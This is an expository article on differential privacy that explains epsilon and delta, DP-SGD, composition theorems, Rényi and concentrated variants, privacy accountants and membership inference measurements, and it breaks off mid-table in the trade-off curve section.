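# Relaxed differential privacy definitions: noise, utility and measured leakage at a given epsilon

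## Privacy budgets, noise and attacks

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for publishing results computed from personal data, such as census tables or trained machine-learning models. It caps how much any one person's record can change the result. The publisher enforces this cap by adding random noise. A number called epsilon (ε), or the "privacy budget", sets how tight the cap is. A smaller ε means stricter protection and usually a less accurate result. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal (2025), in *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning*, trace the definition to a 2006 paper by Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith, and count the US Census Bureau, Google, Apple and Microsoft among its users.

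From 2016 on, researchers introduced relaxed definitions, which are formally weaker than the original and require less noise for the same ε. Models trained with less noise are more accurate, but in experiments attacks on them also succeed more often. The relaxed definitions may trade privacy for accuracy, or they may only correct an earlier overestimate of the risk. Which is true depends on how ε, noise and attacks are related.

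### What epsilon promises

Ted's blog post *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail* starts with a survey about illegal drugs. Each respondent flips a coin in private. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they flip again and answer yes or no according to the second flip. A drug user then has a 75% chance of answering yes and a non-user a 25% chance, so a single answer can change the odds that someone is a user by at most a factor of three. The surveyor can still estimate the overall rate. If 400 of 1,000 people say yes, about 250 of those answers came from the second flip, which leaves about 150 yeses among 500 truthful answers, or 30%.

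The general definition keeps the factor and drops the coins. A mechanism is any randomised procedure that takes a dataset and returns a result, and two datasets are neighbours if they differ in exactly one record. A mechanism M satisfies pure ε-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

In the survey the factor is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1.

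Datasets can "differ in one record" in more than one sense. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), a guide for practitioners, mostly defines neighbouring datasets as those that differ by the addition or removal of one record. Defining them by a swap of one record for another gives a guarantee roughly twice as strong at the same ε. What counts as a record matters even more. If one user can contribute 20 training examples, an ε of 2 for each example becomes an ε of 40 for the user.

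Suppose an attacker knows every record except the target's and initially assigns probability p to the target being in the data. After seeing the output, the attacker can raise that probability to at most p / (p + (1 − p)e^−ε). *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (Kazan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) proves that this bound and the corresponding lower bound are together equivalent to the definition of differential privacy. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (Terada, Ito and colleagues, 2026) instead interprets ε as a limit on a statistical test for membership. If the attacker wrongly flags at most 1% of non-members, ε caps the share of members the attacker can correctly identify.

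| | ε = 1 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio between the two probabilities | 2.7 | 22,026 |
| Highest suspicion, starting from 50% | 73% | 99.995% |
| Highest suspicion, starting from 1% | 2.7% | 99.6% |
| Highest true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate | 2.7% | 99.996% |

The guarantee is meaningful to a person in the dataset at ε = 1, but rules out almost nothing at ε = 10. Yet Ponomareva and colleagues class ε ≤ 1 as strong and ε ≤ 10 as reasonable for machine learning, and describe the second target as "currently undocumented but still widely used". Calling such a weak bound reasonable makes sense only if real attacks reveal much less than the bound allows, which cannot be determined from the definition alone.

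### Sensitivity, privacy loss and delta

The noise a mechanism needs depends on its sensitivity, the most that one record can change the exact answer. A count has sensitivity 1, but a sum of incomes has finite sensitivity only if incomes are capped. The Laplace mechanism satisfies pure ε-differential privacy by adding noise from a sharply peaked, two-sided distribution whose scale is the sensitivity divided by ε. For a single count, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4 at ε = 1 and 0.14 at ε = 10.

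In *The privacy loss random variable*, Ted gives the example of a dataset with 1,000 blue-eyed people, which an attacker is trying to distinguish from a neighbour with 1,001. With Laplace noise at ε = ln 3, a published count of 999 is three times as likely under the true dataset as under the neighbour. A count of 1,000.5 is equally likely under both, and 1,003 is three times as likely under the neighbour, which misleads the attacker. The privacy loss of an output is the logarithm of its likelihood under the true dataset divided by its likelihood under the neighbour. Since the output is random, the privacy loss is a random variable too, and under Laplace noise it always lies between −ε and ε.

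Gaussian (bell-curve) noise behaves differently. With variance 3, the privacy loss of an output o in the same example works out to (1,000.5 − o)/3, which grows without limit as o falls. A published 990 would favour the true dataset by a factor of 33. Such an output is extremely unlikely, but it is possible, and still lower ones are worse, so no finite ε covers them all. Hence the second parameter, delta (δ). A mechanism satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if

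Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

People often describe δ as the probability that the guarantee fails, which is roughly right, but δ also depends on how far the privacy loss exceeds ε. In Ted's example, about 5.4% of outputs have a privacy loss above ln 3, most of them only slightly above. Weighting each by how far it overshoots gives 1.1%, the smallest δ that works at ε = ln 3. The same noise also satisfies other (ε, δ) pairs, such as an ε of about 2.3 at δ = 0.00001, by the exact Gaussian formula that Terada and colleagues give. An ε for Gaussian noise therefore means little without its δ. Kazan and colleagues warn against a related shortcut, reading (ε, δ) as pure ε-differential privacy that holds with probability 1 − δ. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁷, they can show that a 50% suspicion stays between 48% and 52% with probability at least 99%, whereas the shortcut would give 99.99999%.

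The definition also permits a mechanism that exposes each record with probability δ. With a million records and δ = 0.00001, that mechanism would expose ten people on average, so the usual advice is to keep δ far below one over the number of records. With Gaussian noise, the guarantee weakens gradually rather than failing completely.

For a single count, Gaussian noise is larger than Laplace noise. The classical formula sets the Gaussian standard deviation to the sensitivity times √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε, which is about 4.8 for ε just under 1 and δ = 0.00001, compared with 1.4 for Laplace. But Laplace noise scales with the sum of the changes a record can make across all outputs (ℓ1-sensitivity), while Gaussian noise scales with the straight-line length of the change (ℓ2-sensitivity). If one person can shift each of 100 counts by 1, the ℓ1-sensitivity is 100 and the ℓ2-sensitivity is 10, so the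 noise per count is about 141 for Laplace and 48 for Gaussian. Machine learning uses Gaussian noise because a neural network has many thousands or millions of parameters. The noise multiplier, σ, is the noise's standard deviation divided by the sensitivity.

### One training step, thousands of times

The standard way to train a neural network under differential privacy is DP-SGD, in the form that Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, gave it. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which the parameters should move to reduce the model's error on them) and takes a step that way. DP-SGD changes the middle of this procedure:

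1. Sample a batch by including each of the N records independently with probability q, the sampling rate.
2. Compute the gradient of each sampled record separately and clip it: scale any gradient longer than a threshold C down to length C. With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth and one of length 0.5 stays as it is. Adding or removing one record now moves the sum by at most C.
3. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum, and divide by the expected batch size.
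4. Update the parameters with this noisy average.

With 60,000 records, q = 1%, C = 1 and σ = 4, the noise on the sum has a standard deviation of 4 per coordinate. Dividing by the batch size of 600 reduces this to about 0.007, which illustrates why large batches help.

One training step reveals little about anybody, but training takes thousands of steps on the same data, and the privacy losses accumulate. This is called composition. If two releases use independent noise, the probability of seeing both results is the product of the separate probabilities, so the worst-case ratio is e^ε times e^ε, and the budgets add. By that rule, 10,000 steps at ε = 0.01 each add up to ε = 100, which is too large to give a useful guarantee. The rule assumes that the worst output occurs at every step. Better composition theorems, and the relaxed definitions behind many of them, account for how rarely that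 happens.

An accountant is a method for doing this sum. It takes the noise multiplier σ, the sampling rate q and the number of steps, and returns an ε at a chosen δ. Abadi and colleagues compared two accountants on the same training parameters, with q = 1%, σ = 4, 10,000 steps and δ = 0.00001. The best earlier theorem gave ε ≈ 9.34, and their own accountant gave ε ≈ 1.26. Ignoring δ, a 50% suspicion could rise to at most 99.99% under the first figure and 78% under the second.

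Developers usually fix a target ε and δ, then use a privacy accountant to find the smallest amount of noise that meets the target. This is called calibration. An accountant that gives tighter bounds lets them add less noise, which changes the resulting model.

### Membership inference

A membership inference attack tries to tell whether a given record was in the training data. Revealing this can itself be damaging, for example if the training data came from patients with one disease. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) defines the attack as a game. Someone trains a model on a random sample, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from the training set or from the general population. The attacker sees the record and the model, and guesses where the record came from.

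Their loss-threshold attack needs one query. The attacker runs the model on the record, computes the loss, and compares it with the model's average training loss, which developers often publish. A loss below that average suggests the record was in the training data, because models tend to fit examples they have seen more closely than new ones. According to *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026), noise counters this by narrowing the gap between members' and non-members' losses until the two are hard to tell apart.

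To score an attack, Yeom and colleagues use membership advantage, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Suppose an attacker tests 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, with these invented results:

| | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker guesses "member" | 620 | 450 |
| Attacker guesses "non-member" | 380 | 550 |

The attack has a true positive rate of 0.62 and a false positive rate of 0.45. Its advantage, the difference between the two, is 0.17, where random guessing would score 0 and a perfect attack 1.

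Without differential privacy, leakage varies widely between datasets. Yeom and colleagues tested an attack on three image datasets, using equal numbers of members and non-members, and it identified over 99% of members in each. Its precision, the share of "member" guesses that were right, was 50.5% on MNIST (handwritten digits), 69.4% on CIFAR-10 and 87.4% on CIFAR-100 (photographs in 10 and 100 classes). Those figures correspond to advantages of roughly 0.02, 0.56 and 0.86. The MNIST model generalised well and leaked almost nothing to the attack, even without added noise. However, a model can leak without overfitting. Yeom and colleagues also built a training algorithm that generalises normally but reveals membership to anyone holding a secret key.

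### Noise, certified epsilon and measured leakage

Arguments about relaxed definitions go wrong when they confuse noise, certified epsilon and measured leakage. The developer sets the noise and knows it exactly. The certified epsilon is an upper bound on the privacy loss at a stated δ, proved from the noise setting using a privacy accountant, and a better proof can lower it. Measured leakage is how well one particular attack did against one released model. It is only a lower bound on what could leak, because a better attack could extract more.

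The last two can be compared on the same scale. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal give the constraints that (ε, δ)-differential privacy places on an attacker's error rates. If δ is left out, one constraint is that the false positive rate plus e^ε times the false negative rate must be at least 1. In the table above, those rates are 0.45 and 0.38, so e^ε is at least 0.55/0.38 and ε is at least 0.37. Setting sampling error aside, no proof could certify an ε below 0.37 for that model.

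Advantage summarises the same evidence but loses information. An attack that correctly identifies 2% of members and wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members has an advantage of only 0.019, yet it flags members at 20 times the rate of non-members, which implies an ε of at least 3.

A certified ε limits the advantage any attack can reach, but how tight that limit is depends on the proof. At ε = 1, the formula in Yeom and colleagues, e^ε − 1, gives a bound of 1.72, which rules nothing out because advantage cannot exceed 1. *That which we call private* (Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues, 2019) tightened the bound to 0.63. Adding the two error-rate constraints lowers it to 0.46.

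The true privacy loss, the smallest ε that holds for the mechanism at the chosen δ, lies between the two bounds. Erlingsson and colleagues call this gap the "region of privacy", and it can be very wide. For a logistic regression they trained with a noise multiplier of 6.99, the best accountant gave an upper bound of ε = 1, while the attack identified 5.6% of members at a 5% false positive rate. They convert that result into a lower bound of 0.006. Using the ratio of the two rates instead gives a tighter bound of about 0.11, still far below 1.

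Part of the gap arises because the proof and the attack assume different adversaries. The proof behind DP-SGD covers an adversary who may control all the other training records and who sees every noisy gradient. The loss-threshold attack queries only the finished model, once, about an ordinary record, so a weak result from it is poor evidence that stronger attacks would fail. Some audits plant conspicuous records, called canaries, to raise the lower bound. The lower bound can also be misleading, because an attack will score well against a model that leaks nothing if members and non-members differ for some unrelated reason, such as a stray pixel in every training image.

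*Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026) derives a limit on attack accuracy from the noise multiplier and the training schedule, without using ε. None of the membership attacks in its experiments exceeded that limit.

In 2019 Bargav Jayaraman and David Evans trained models to the same certified ε under several definitions and found that attacks did better against the ones calibrated with relaxed definitions. Erlingsson and colleagues worried that a casual reader might conclude that such definitions should be avoided because they "increase the measured privacy leakage". They replied that the privacy loss of a concrete mechanism does not depend on how it is analysed. The two claims are compatible, since the experiment compared different models at the same ε, while the reply was about a single fixed mechanism. It remains open whether a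 relaxed definition trades privacy for utility or removes noise that only a loose proof had required, and whether leakage changes with the noise when the certified ε stays the same.

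## How each definition turns noise into an epsilon

Suppose a statistics office publishes 100 counts from one dataset and adds Gaussian noise to each. One person can change every count by 1, so each release has sensitivity 1. The office wants the 100 releases together to satisfy differential privacy with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. With the oldest method of adding up the privacy loss, it needs noise with a standard deviation σ of 572. Later methods reduce this to 300, then 49, then 37. All four noise levels meet the target, but the older methods require more noise because their proofs overestimate the privacy loss.

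### Adding up epsilons

Naive composition, the rule that budgets simply add, applies to the deltas as well as the epsilons. The office therefore allots ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁷ to each count, and the classical Gaussian formula gives

σ = √(2 ln(1.25/10⁻⁷)) / 0.01 ≈ 5.72 / 0.01 ≈ 572.

For pure differential privacy, no composition rule is better than adding the epsilons. Steinke (2022) proves this in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* with a Laplace noise example in which some outputs have a privacy loss equal to the full sum of the epsilons. But such an output occurs only if every noise draw lands on the same side of zero, which for 100 counts has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹.

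Advanced composition, which Cynthia Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan proved in 2010, makes use of this rarity. In most runs some of the losses are positive and others negative, and they partly cancel. The total drifts slowly upwards, with a random fluctuation that grows like √k for k releases. The theorem covers k releases that each satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy. For any δ′ above zero, the whole set satisfies it with a delta of kδ + δ′ and an epsilon of

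ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

The first term allows for the fluctuation and the last for the average loss. If the office splits its δ equally between the individual counts and δ′, each count can have an ε of about 0.0195, nearly twice the naive allotment, and σ falls to 300. Dwork and Rothblum (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, later halved the last term, which lowers σ to 294.

Much of the remaining slack comes from allowing for rare outputs twice. Turning each count's noise into an ε and a δ contributes a factor of √(2 ln(1.25/δ)), here 5.84, and adding up the counts contributes another of √(2 ln(1/δ′)), here 4.94. Bun and Steinke (2016) point out in *Concentrated Differential Privacy* that one such factor is enough for Gaussian noise. The theorem needs both because it has to hold for every mechanism with the given ε and δ, including ones that behave much worse than Gaussian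 noise. Choosing the parameters also gets harder when the releases differ, because computing the tightest combined guarantee is then #P-hard, so an efficient exact method is unlikely to exist.

The office could avoid most of this excess noise by treating the 100 counts as a single release. In *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019) show that several Gaussian releases have exactly the same privacy level as one release with less noise. For 100 equal counts, that one release has a standard deviation of σ/10, so the classical formula needs a σ of only 48. Nearly all the excess in the σ values of 572 and 300 therefore comes from converting each count's privacy level to an ε and a δ before adding them.

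(The classical formula has its own problem at the other end of the scale. It assumes that ε is at most 1, and Zhao and colleagues list a dozen papers that used it with larger values for which the noise was too small to give the stated guarantee.)

### Converting once, at the end

The relaxed definitions describe privacy loss in a form that can be added across releases, so the conversion to ε and δ happens only at the last step. They are modeled on Gaussian noise. For a release with sensitivity 1 and Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the privacy loss is also Gaussian, with mean ρ = 1/(2σ²) and variance 2ρ. Independent losses add, so the total after k releases has mean kρ and variance 2kρ.

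Dwork and Rothblum's concentrated differential privacy (CDP) requires the mean privacy loss to be at most μ and the deviations from the mean to have tails at least as thin as those of a bell curve with standard deviation τ. Over k releases with the same μ and τ, these limits grow to kμ and √k·τ. The chance of a loss above μ + tτ is at most e^(−t²/2), and setting this bound equal to δ gives ε = μ + τ√(2 ln(1/δ)).

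CDP has an awkward flaw. An analyst who processes a published result further, without touching the data again, can end up with an output that no longer meets the same CDP bound. Bun and Steinke give an example, and their own version, zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), removes the problem. It measures the difference between two output distributions P and Q, one for each of two neighbouring datasets, by their Rényi divergence. If Z is the privacy loss when the output comes from P, the Rényi divergence of order α is

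D_α(P‖Q) = ln E[e^((α−1)Z)] / (α − 1), for α > 1.

The expectation inside the logarithm is the moment generating function of the privacy loss. Raising α puts more weight on large losses. As α approaches 1, the divergence approaches the mean loss, and as α approaches infinity, it approaches the largest possible loss, which is the ε of pure differential privacy. A Rényi divergence is therefore not a variance, though the two are easy to confuse for Gaussian noise, where ρ determines both the mean and the variance of the loss.

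A mechanism satisfies ρ-zCDP if D_α ≤ ρα at every order α above 1, for all neighbouring datasets. The ρ values of successive releases add, and the conversion is

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

For the office's counts, the total ρ is 100/(2σ²) = 50/σ². Setting ε to 1 gives ρ = (√12.51 − √11.51)² ≈ 0.0208, so σ = √(50/0.0208) ≈ 49. CDP gives the same answer because, for Gaussian noise, μ equals ρ and τ equals √(2ρ).

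This calculation is exact up to the conversion, because Gaussian noise meets the zCDP limit exactly at every order. The conversion then loses precision in two places. First, the proof uses Markov's inequality, a general bound on tail probabilities, to bound the probability that the loss exceeds 1. At σ = 49 the bound is 1 in 100,000, while the actual probability is about 8 in 10 million. Second, the proof takes that bound as δ, although the definition of δ weights each outcome by how far its loss exceeds 1, as in Ted's blue-eyed example. The weighted figure is about 3 in 100 million, so the conversion overstates δ by a factor of more than 300.

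Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, relaxed the requirement further. Rényi differential privacy (RDP) limits the divergence at one order at a time. In practice an analyst keeps a list of limits, one for each of several orders, and adds them up separately. At the end, each order gives a valid ε,

ε = D_α + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1),

and the analyst reports the smallest. For the office's counts, the best order is about 24.5 and σ is again 49, since minimising this expression for Gaussian noise yields the zCDP formula. A short list of orders is usually enough. Mironov tried 13 fixed ones on a mixture of mechanisms and got almost the same bounds as with the best possible order. For the 100 counts, the best order on that list is 32, which requires a σ of about 50.

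The moments accountant of Abadi and colleagues, which lowered the ε of their training run from 9.34 to 1.26, is an earlier form of the same calculation. At selected values of λ, it tracks ln E[e^(λZ)], which equals λ times the Rényi divergence of order λ + 1. These quantities also add up across steps, and Markov's inequality again turns the total into an ε and a δ. Abadi and colleagues used this calculation as a proof tool, and Mironov later based a definition of privacy on it.

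Researchers have since tightened the conversion. The sharpest of Bun and Steinke's own refinements brings σ down from 49 to about 43. Borja Balle and colleagues published a better one for RDP in 2020,

ε = D_α + ln(1 − 1/α) − ln(δα)/(α − 1),

which brings it to 40. *Improving the Privacy and Practicality of Objective Perturbation* (2024), a paper on private linear models, keeps the simple formula for exposition and uses the tighter ones in its experiments.

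Such improvements have a limit. Riess, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal conversion from Rényi Differential Privacy to f-Differential Privacy*, found the best possible rule for turning RDP limits into limits on an attacker's error rates. At each false positive rate, the rule takes the strongest limit that any single order implies, and no other rule based on the RDP limits alone can give a stronger one.

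Some information is still lost, because mechanisms less private than Gaussian noise can satisfy the same RDP or zCDP limits. *Optimal Conversion from Zero-Concentrated to Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Chen, Pandey and Awan, 2026) measures this loss for zCDP by starting with a Gaussian release, keeping only its ρ, and working out what guarantee can be recovered. In the worst case, the recovered guarantee matches that of a Gaussian release with half the noise. For budgets as small as the office's, it is weaker than the original by a factor of about 1.25. Randomised response, the coin-flip method from the drug survey, makes the loss unavoidable.

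### Keeping the whole distribution

Lossless accountants avoid this loss by tracking the whole distribution of the privacy loss, or a curve that contains the same information. To combine releases, they compute the distribution of the sum of the losses. The conversion is then exact for that distribution: at a given ε, the smallest valid δ is the average of max(0, 1 − e^(ε−Z)). The price is usually heavier numerical work, though for Gaussian noise a formula is enough. With m = √k/σ for k releases, and Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve,

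δ = Φ(m/2 − ε/m) − e^ε · Φ(−m/2 − ε/m).

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the solution is m = 0.268, so 100 counts need a σ of 37.3. At that noise level, the total privacy loss has a mean of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.27, so a loss of 1 is about 3.6 standard deviations above the mean.

The same formula shows what the other methods' noise levels really guarantee:

| Method | What adds up | σ for a certified ε of 1 | Exact ε at that σ |
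|---|---|---|---|
| Naive composition | ε and δ | 572 | 0.05 |
| Advanced composition | ε (roughly as √k) and δ | 300 | 0.10 |
| CDP, zCDP or RDP, standard conversion | Limits on the distribution of the loss | 49 | 0.74 |
| RDP, tighter conversion | The divergence at each order | 40 | 0.92 |
| Lossless accountant | The whole distribution of the loss | 37 | 1.00 |

(δ = 0.00001 throughout.)

An office that calibrates with naive composition certifies ε = 1 but actually provides ε = 0.05. If it switches to a lossless accountant and recalibrates, the typical error in each count shrinks by a factor of 15. The ε = 1 certificate remains correct, but the people in the data lose the extra protection they had beyond it. Most of the benefit comes from avoiding early conversion, which accounts for the drop from 300 to 49. The further drop from 49 to 37 matters far less.

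### Why model training needs RDP rather than zCDP

zCDP and RDP are interchangeable for the 100 counts but differ greatly for DP-SGD, because each training step uses only a random sample of the records. If a record enters a batch with probability q = 1%, most steps reveal nothing about it, so the certified ε should fall accordingly.

Take a single step with sensitivity 1. Without the target's record, the output follows a bell curve around 0. With it, the output follows the same curve with probability 1 − q and a curve around 1 with probability q. When q is small and the order is moderate, the Rényi divergence is approximately

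D_α ≈ (α/2) · q² · (e^(1/σ²) − 1).

Sampling 1% of the records therefore cuts the divergence by a factor of about 10,000. At very high orders this benefit disappears. They put nearly all the weight on extreme outputs, which almost always come from steps that did use the record, and the divergence is at least

α/(2σ²) − α ln(1/q)/(α − 1).

As α grows, the first term dominates, and this term equals the divergence without sampling. zCDP requires a single ρ that holds at every order, so sampling cannot reduce ρ below 1/(2σ²), its value without sampling.

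For the training run of Abadi and colleagues, with q = 1%, σ = 4, 10,000 steps and δ = 0.00001, plain zCDP gives each step a ρ of 1/32, for a total of 312.5 and a certified ε of about 432. Under RDP, the analyst can choose order 20, where the approximation gives a total divergence of 0.64 and the conversion adds 0.61. The resulting ε of 1.25 is close to the 1.26 that Abadi and colleagues reported. The high-order problem begins only above an order of about 150, and under RDP the analyst can ignore those orders. Mironov was referring to this kind of flexibility when noting that limits on one moment at a time are less restrictive and allow more accurate numerical results.

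### When RDP beats a lossless accountant

A lossless accountant should never do worse than RDP if both start from the same description of the worst case. *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?* (Bok, 2026) shows that they can start from different descriptions. The result concerns a common variant of DP-SGD in which batches have a fixed size and neighbouring datasets differ in one replaced record. Replacing a record can swap a clipped gradient for one pointing in the opposite direction, so the sum of gradients can change by twice the clipping threshold.

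Both kinds of accountant rely on a dominating pair, which is a pair of simple distributions at least as easy to tell apart as the outputs of a training step on any two neighbouring datasets. For a lossless accountant, the pair must be the worst case at every strength of evidence. In Bok's setting, one pair is the worst case for outputs that favour the first dataset, and its reverse is the worst case for outputs that favour the second. Neither pair covers both cases, so the accountant combines them into an artificial pair that is more pessimistic than either, and the pessimism builds up over thousands of steps.

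An RDP accountant needs the worst case only at the order it is using, and a single pair of distributions is enough for that. Bok proves that this pair consists of mixtures of two-dimensional Gaussians. One mixture represents the original record and the other represents its replacement. Their centres form an isosceles triangle with the point that represents a batch containing neither record.

These are some of Bok's results for a sampling rate of 1% and δ = 10⁻⁶:

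| Noise multiplier σ | Steps | ε, Bok's Rényi accountant | ε, lossless accountant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 13.77 | 10.27 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 17.79 | 16.96 |
| 2 | 250 | 1.77 | 1.34 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 2.44 | 2.51 |
| 2 | 16,000 | 10.48 | 11.83 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 16,000 | 3.46 | 3.75 |

The Rényi accountant does better in long training runs with moderate noise. At this δ its largest saving is about 13%, and with a σ of 8 the two accountants differ by only a few percent in long runs. In short runs it does worse, sometimes much worse. At a sampling rate of 0.25%, σ = 2 and 250 steps, it gives an ε of 1.03, while a lossless accountant gives 0.33. Converting to ε and δ still loses precision, which matters most when the total privacy loss is small.

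With σ = 1, the lossless accountant gives a lower epsilon than the Rényi accountant in every case that Bok tabulates at δ = 10⁻⁶. With so little noise, sampling no longer helps above an order of about 3, so the Rényi accountant has to use very low orders, where the conversion adds a lot to epsilon. At order 2, the conversion alone contributes 12.4 of the 13.77 in the table's first row.

Bok also compares the accountants in the limit of many steps and a small sampling rate, where the total privacy loss looks like that of a single Gaussian release. At σ = 2, the variance of that loss is 27% lower in the Rényi analysis than in the lossless analysis, which explains why the advantage appears as the number of steps grows.

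"Lossless" describes how an accountant adds and converts the loss, but the ε it returns can still be too high if its worst-case pair is too pessimistic. A lower ε from Bok's accountant doesn't change the trained model, because the noise is the same. Whether a lossless accountant could work with a less pessimistic pair is an open question. The issue does not arise for the office's 100 counts, because plain Gaussian noise has the same worst-case pair at every order and every strength of evidence, and 37 remains the minimum.

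### A weaker promise or a tighter calculation

All the methods so far used Gaussian noise and gave the same guarantee, an ε at a stated δ. People also call a definition relaxed when it gives a weaker guarantee. The statistics office could have kept pure differential privacy, with a hard limit of 1 on the privacy loss, by adding Laplace noise with a standard deviation of 141 to each count. Gaussian noise with a σ of 37 makes the counts almost four times as accurate but removes the limit, so the loss exceeds 1 in about one run in 6,200 and exceeds 2 in about one run in eight trillion.

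Critics of the weaker promise can point to ordinary runs as well as such rare events, because the average privacy loss of the 100 Gaussian releases is 0.036, against 0.005 for the Laplace releases. If the office assessed the Laplace releases at δ = 0.00001, it could certify an ε of 0.48, so labelling both designs "ε = 1" hides a real difference in protection.

The weaker guarantee is also harder for a person to use. Pure differential privacy limits the increase in the probability of any bad outcome to a factor of e^ε, however likely the outcome was to begin with. Under RDP, the factor depends on the original probability. In Mironov's example, a mechanism with a limit of 0.1 at order 10 can raise a 50% chance to at most 58.6%, but it can raise a one-in-a-million chance to 4.36 in a million. Someone worried about a rare and serious harm therefore gets the loosest guarantee, and has to estimate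 the original risk to work out how much it could rise. Mironov concedes that this type of guarantee is "conceptually weaker and more onerous in application". Dwork and Rothblum similarly concede that under CDP, if τ equals ε, the privacy loss can exceed ε quite often, whereas (ε, δ)-differential privacy would allow this only with a tiny probability.

Defenders reply that pure differential privacy is the wrong comparison. Gaussian noise can never satisfy it, and the usual alternative since 2006 has been (ε, δ)-differential privacy. That definition is weaker than zCDP in one important respect, because it permits a mechanism that exposes each record with probability δ. Such an exposure makes both the privacy loss and the Rényi divergence at every order infinite, so neither zCDP nor RDP allows it. Even a weak RDP limit leaves an attacker with some doubt. With a limit of ε at order 2, the chance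 that an output multiplies the attacker's odds by more than β is at most e^ε/β. Under zCDP, the chance of a large loss falls much faster, like the tail of a bell curve.

This stricter requirement rules out many algorithms that first run a noisy test of whether the dataset is safe to analyse and then release a result that protects people only if the test was right. Bun and Steinke also show that an accurate histogram over k categories needs a dataset whose size grows with √(log k) under zCDP, while under (ε, δ)-differential privacy the required size need not depend on k.

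On catastrophic failures the reply seems right to me to the extent that the publisher reports the zCDP or RDP limit.

 If the office publishes only ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, readers have no way to know that the mechanism excludes total exposure.

The dispute over the weaker promise is mostly irrelevant to DP-SGD. The version that Abadi and colleagues published already used Gaussian noise and stated its guarantee with a δ. Developers who use RDP today use it only as an intermediate step in the proof and still convert to an ε and a δ at the end.

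Switching from Laplace noise with naive composition to Gaussian noise with RDP weakens the guarantee and tightens the privacy accounting, so the drop in noise comes from both. Even when the guarantee stays the same, the effect on privacy depends on how the developer uses the lower ε. In the training run of Abadi and colleagues, a developer who keeps the noise the same and reports ε = 1.26 instead of 9.34 gives an attacker the same information as before. A developer who keeps 9.34 as the target and reduces the noise until the new accountant returns that value gets a more accurate model with less protection.

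## When more noise must mean less leakage

Suppose the statistics office has published its 100 counts with a σ of 37. A reader can add independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of √(49² − 37²), about 32, to each count. The variances add, so the resulting counts have exactly the same distribution as if the office had used a σ of 49.

Suppose someone finds a good attack on counts with a σ of 49. An attacker who holds the less noisy counts can add enough Gaussian noise to bring σ up to 49, run the same attack and succeed just as often. The best attack on the less noisy counts is therefore at least as good as the best attack on the noisier ones. This argument doesn't depend on ε, and it works for any two levels of Gaussian noise and any attack, including unknown ones.

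Whether more noise means less leakage depends on the shape of the noise. Raising the scale of Laplace noise from b₁ to b₂ can't increase leakage, because the same result comes from leaving the already noisy figure alone with probability (b₁/b₂)² and otherwise adding fresh Laplace noise of scale b₂. But suppose the office flipped a coin and moved a count up or down by 0.5. True counts of 1,000 and 1,001 could then both appear as 1,000.5. If the office moved counts by 0.6 instead, 1,000 would appear as 999.4 or 1,000.6, and 1,001 as 1,000.4 or 1,001.6, so every published figure would reveal the true count.

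### Trade-off curves

Measuring how much the extra noise helps takes a yardstick that covers all attacks at once. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, built one from the two errors an attacker can make. Let P be the distribution of the output without the target's record and Q the distribution with it. For each false positive rate α, the trade-off curve T(P, Q) gives the lowest false negative rate that any test can reach:

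T(P, Q)(α) = the smallest false negative rate among tests with a false positive rate of at most α.

Random guessing gives 1 − α, and no curve can lie above that line. A lower curve means the two datasets are easier to tell apart. The best test at each α is a threshold on the likelihood ratio, or equivalently on the privacy loss, so the curve describes an attack that someone who knows P and Q could carry out.

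An (ε, δ) guarantee bounds the curve from below with straight lines, which are the two error-rate constraints from earlier. A single (ε, δ) pair gives a crude lower bound. The privacy profile gives a lower bound for every ε, and together these bounds determine the curve exactly, so the profile and the curve contain the same information.

For Gaussian noise the curve has a formula with one parameter, μ, the distance between the centres of the two bell curves divided by their standard deviation:

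G_μ(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ).

A mechanism satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy (μ-GDP) if its curve never falls below G_μ for any pair of neighbouring datasets. One release with sensitivity 1 has μ = 1/σ. The office's 100 counts amount to one release with a standard deviation of σ/10, so their μ is 10/σ. The best advantage any attack can reach is the widest gap between the curve and random guessing, which works out to

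advantage = 2Φ(μ/2) − 1.

The table applies these formulas to the four noise levels that the office would choose under different accounting methods, all of which certify ε = 1 at δ = 0.00001.

| σ | μ | Best possible advantage | Best true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 572 | 0.017 | 0.007 | 1.05% |
| 300 | 0.033 | 0.013 | 1.09% |
| 49 | 0.20 | 0.081 | 1.7% |
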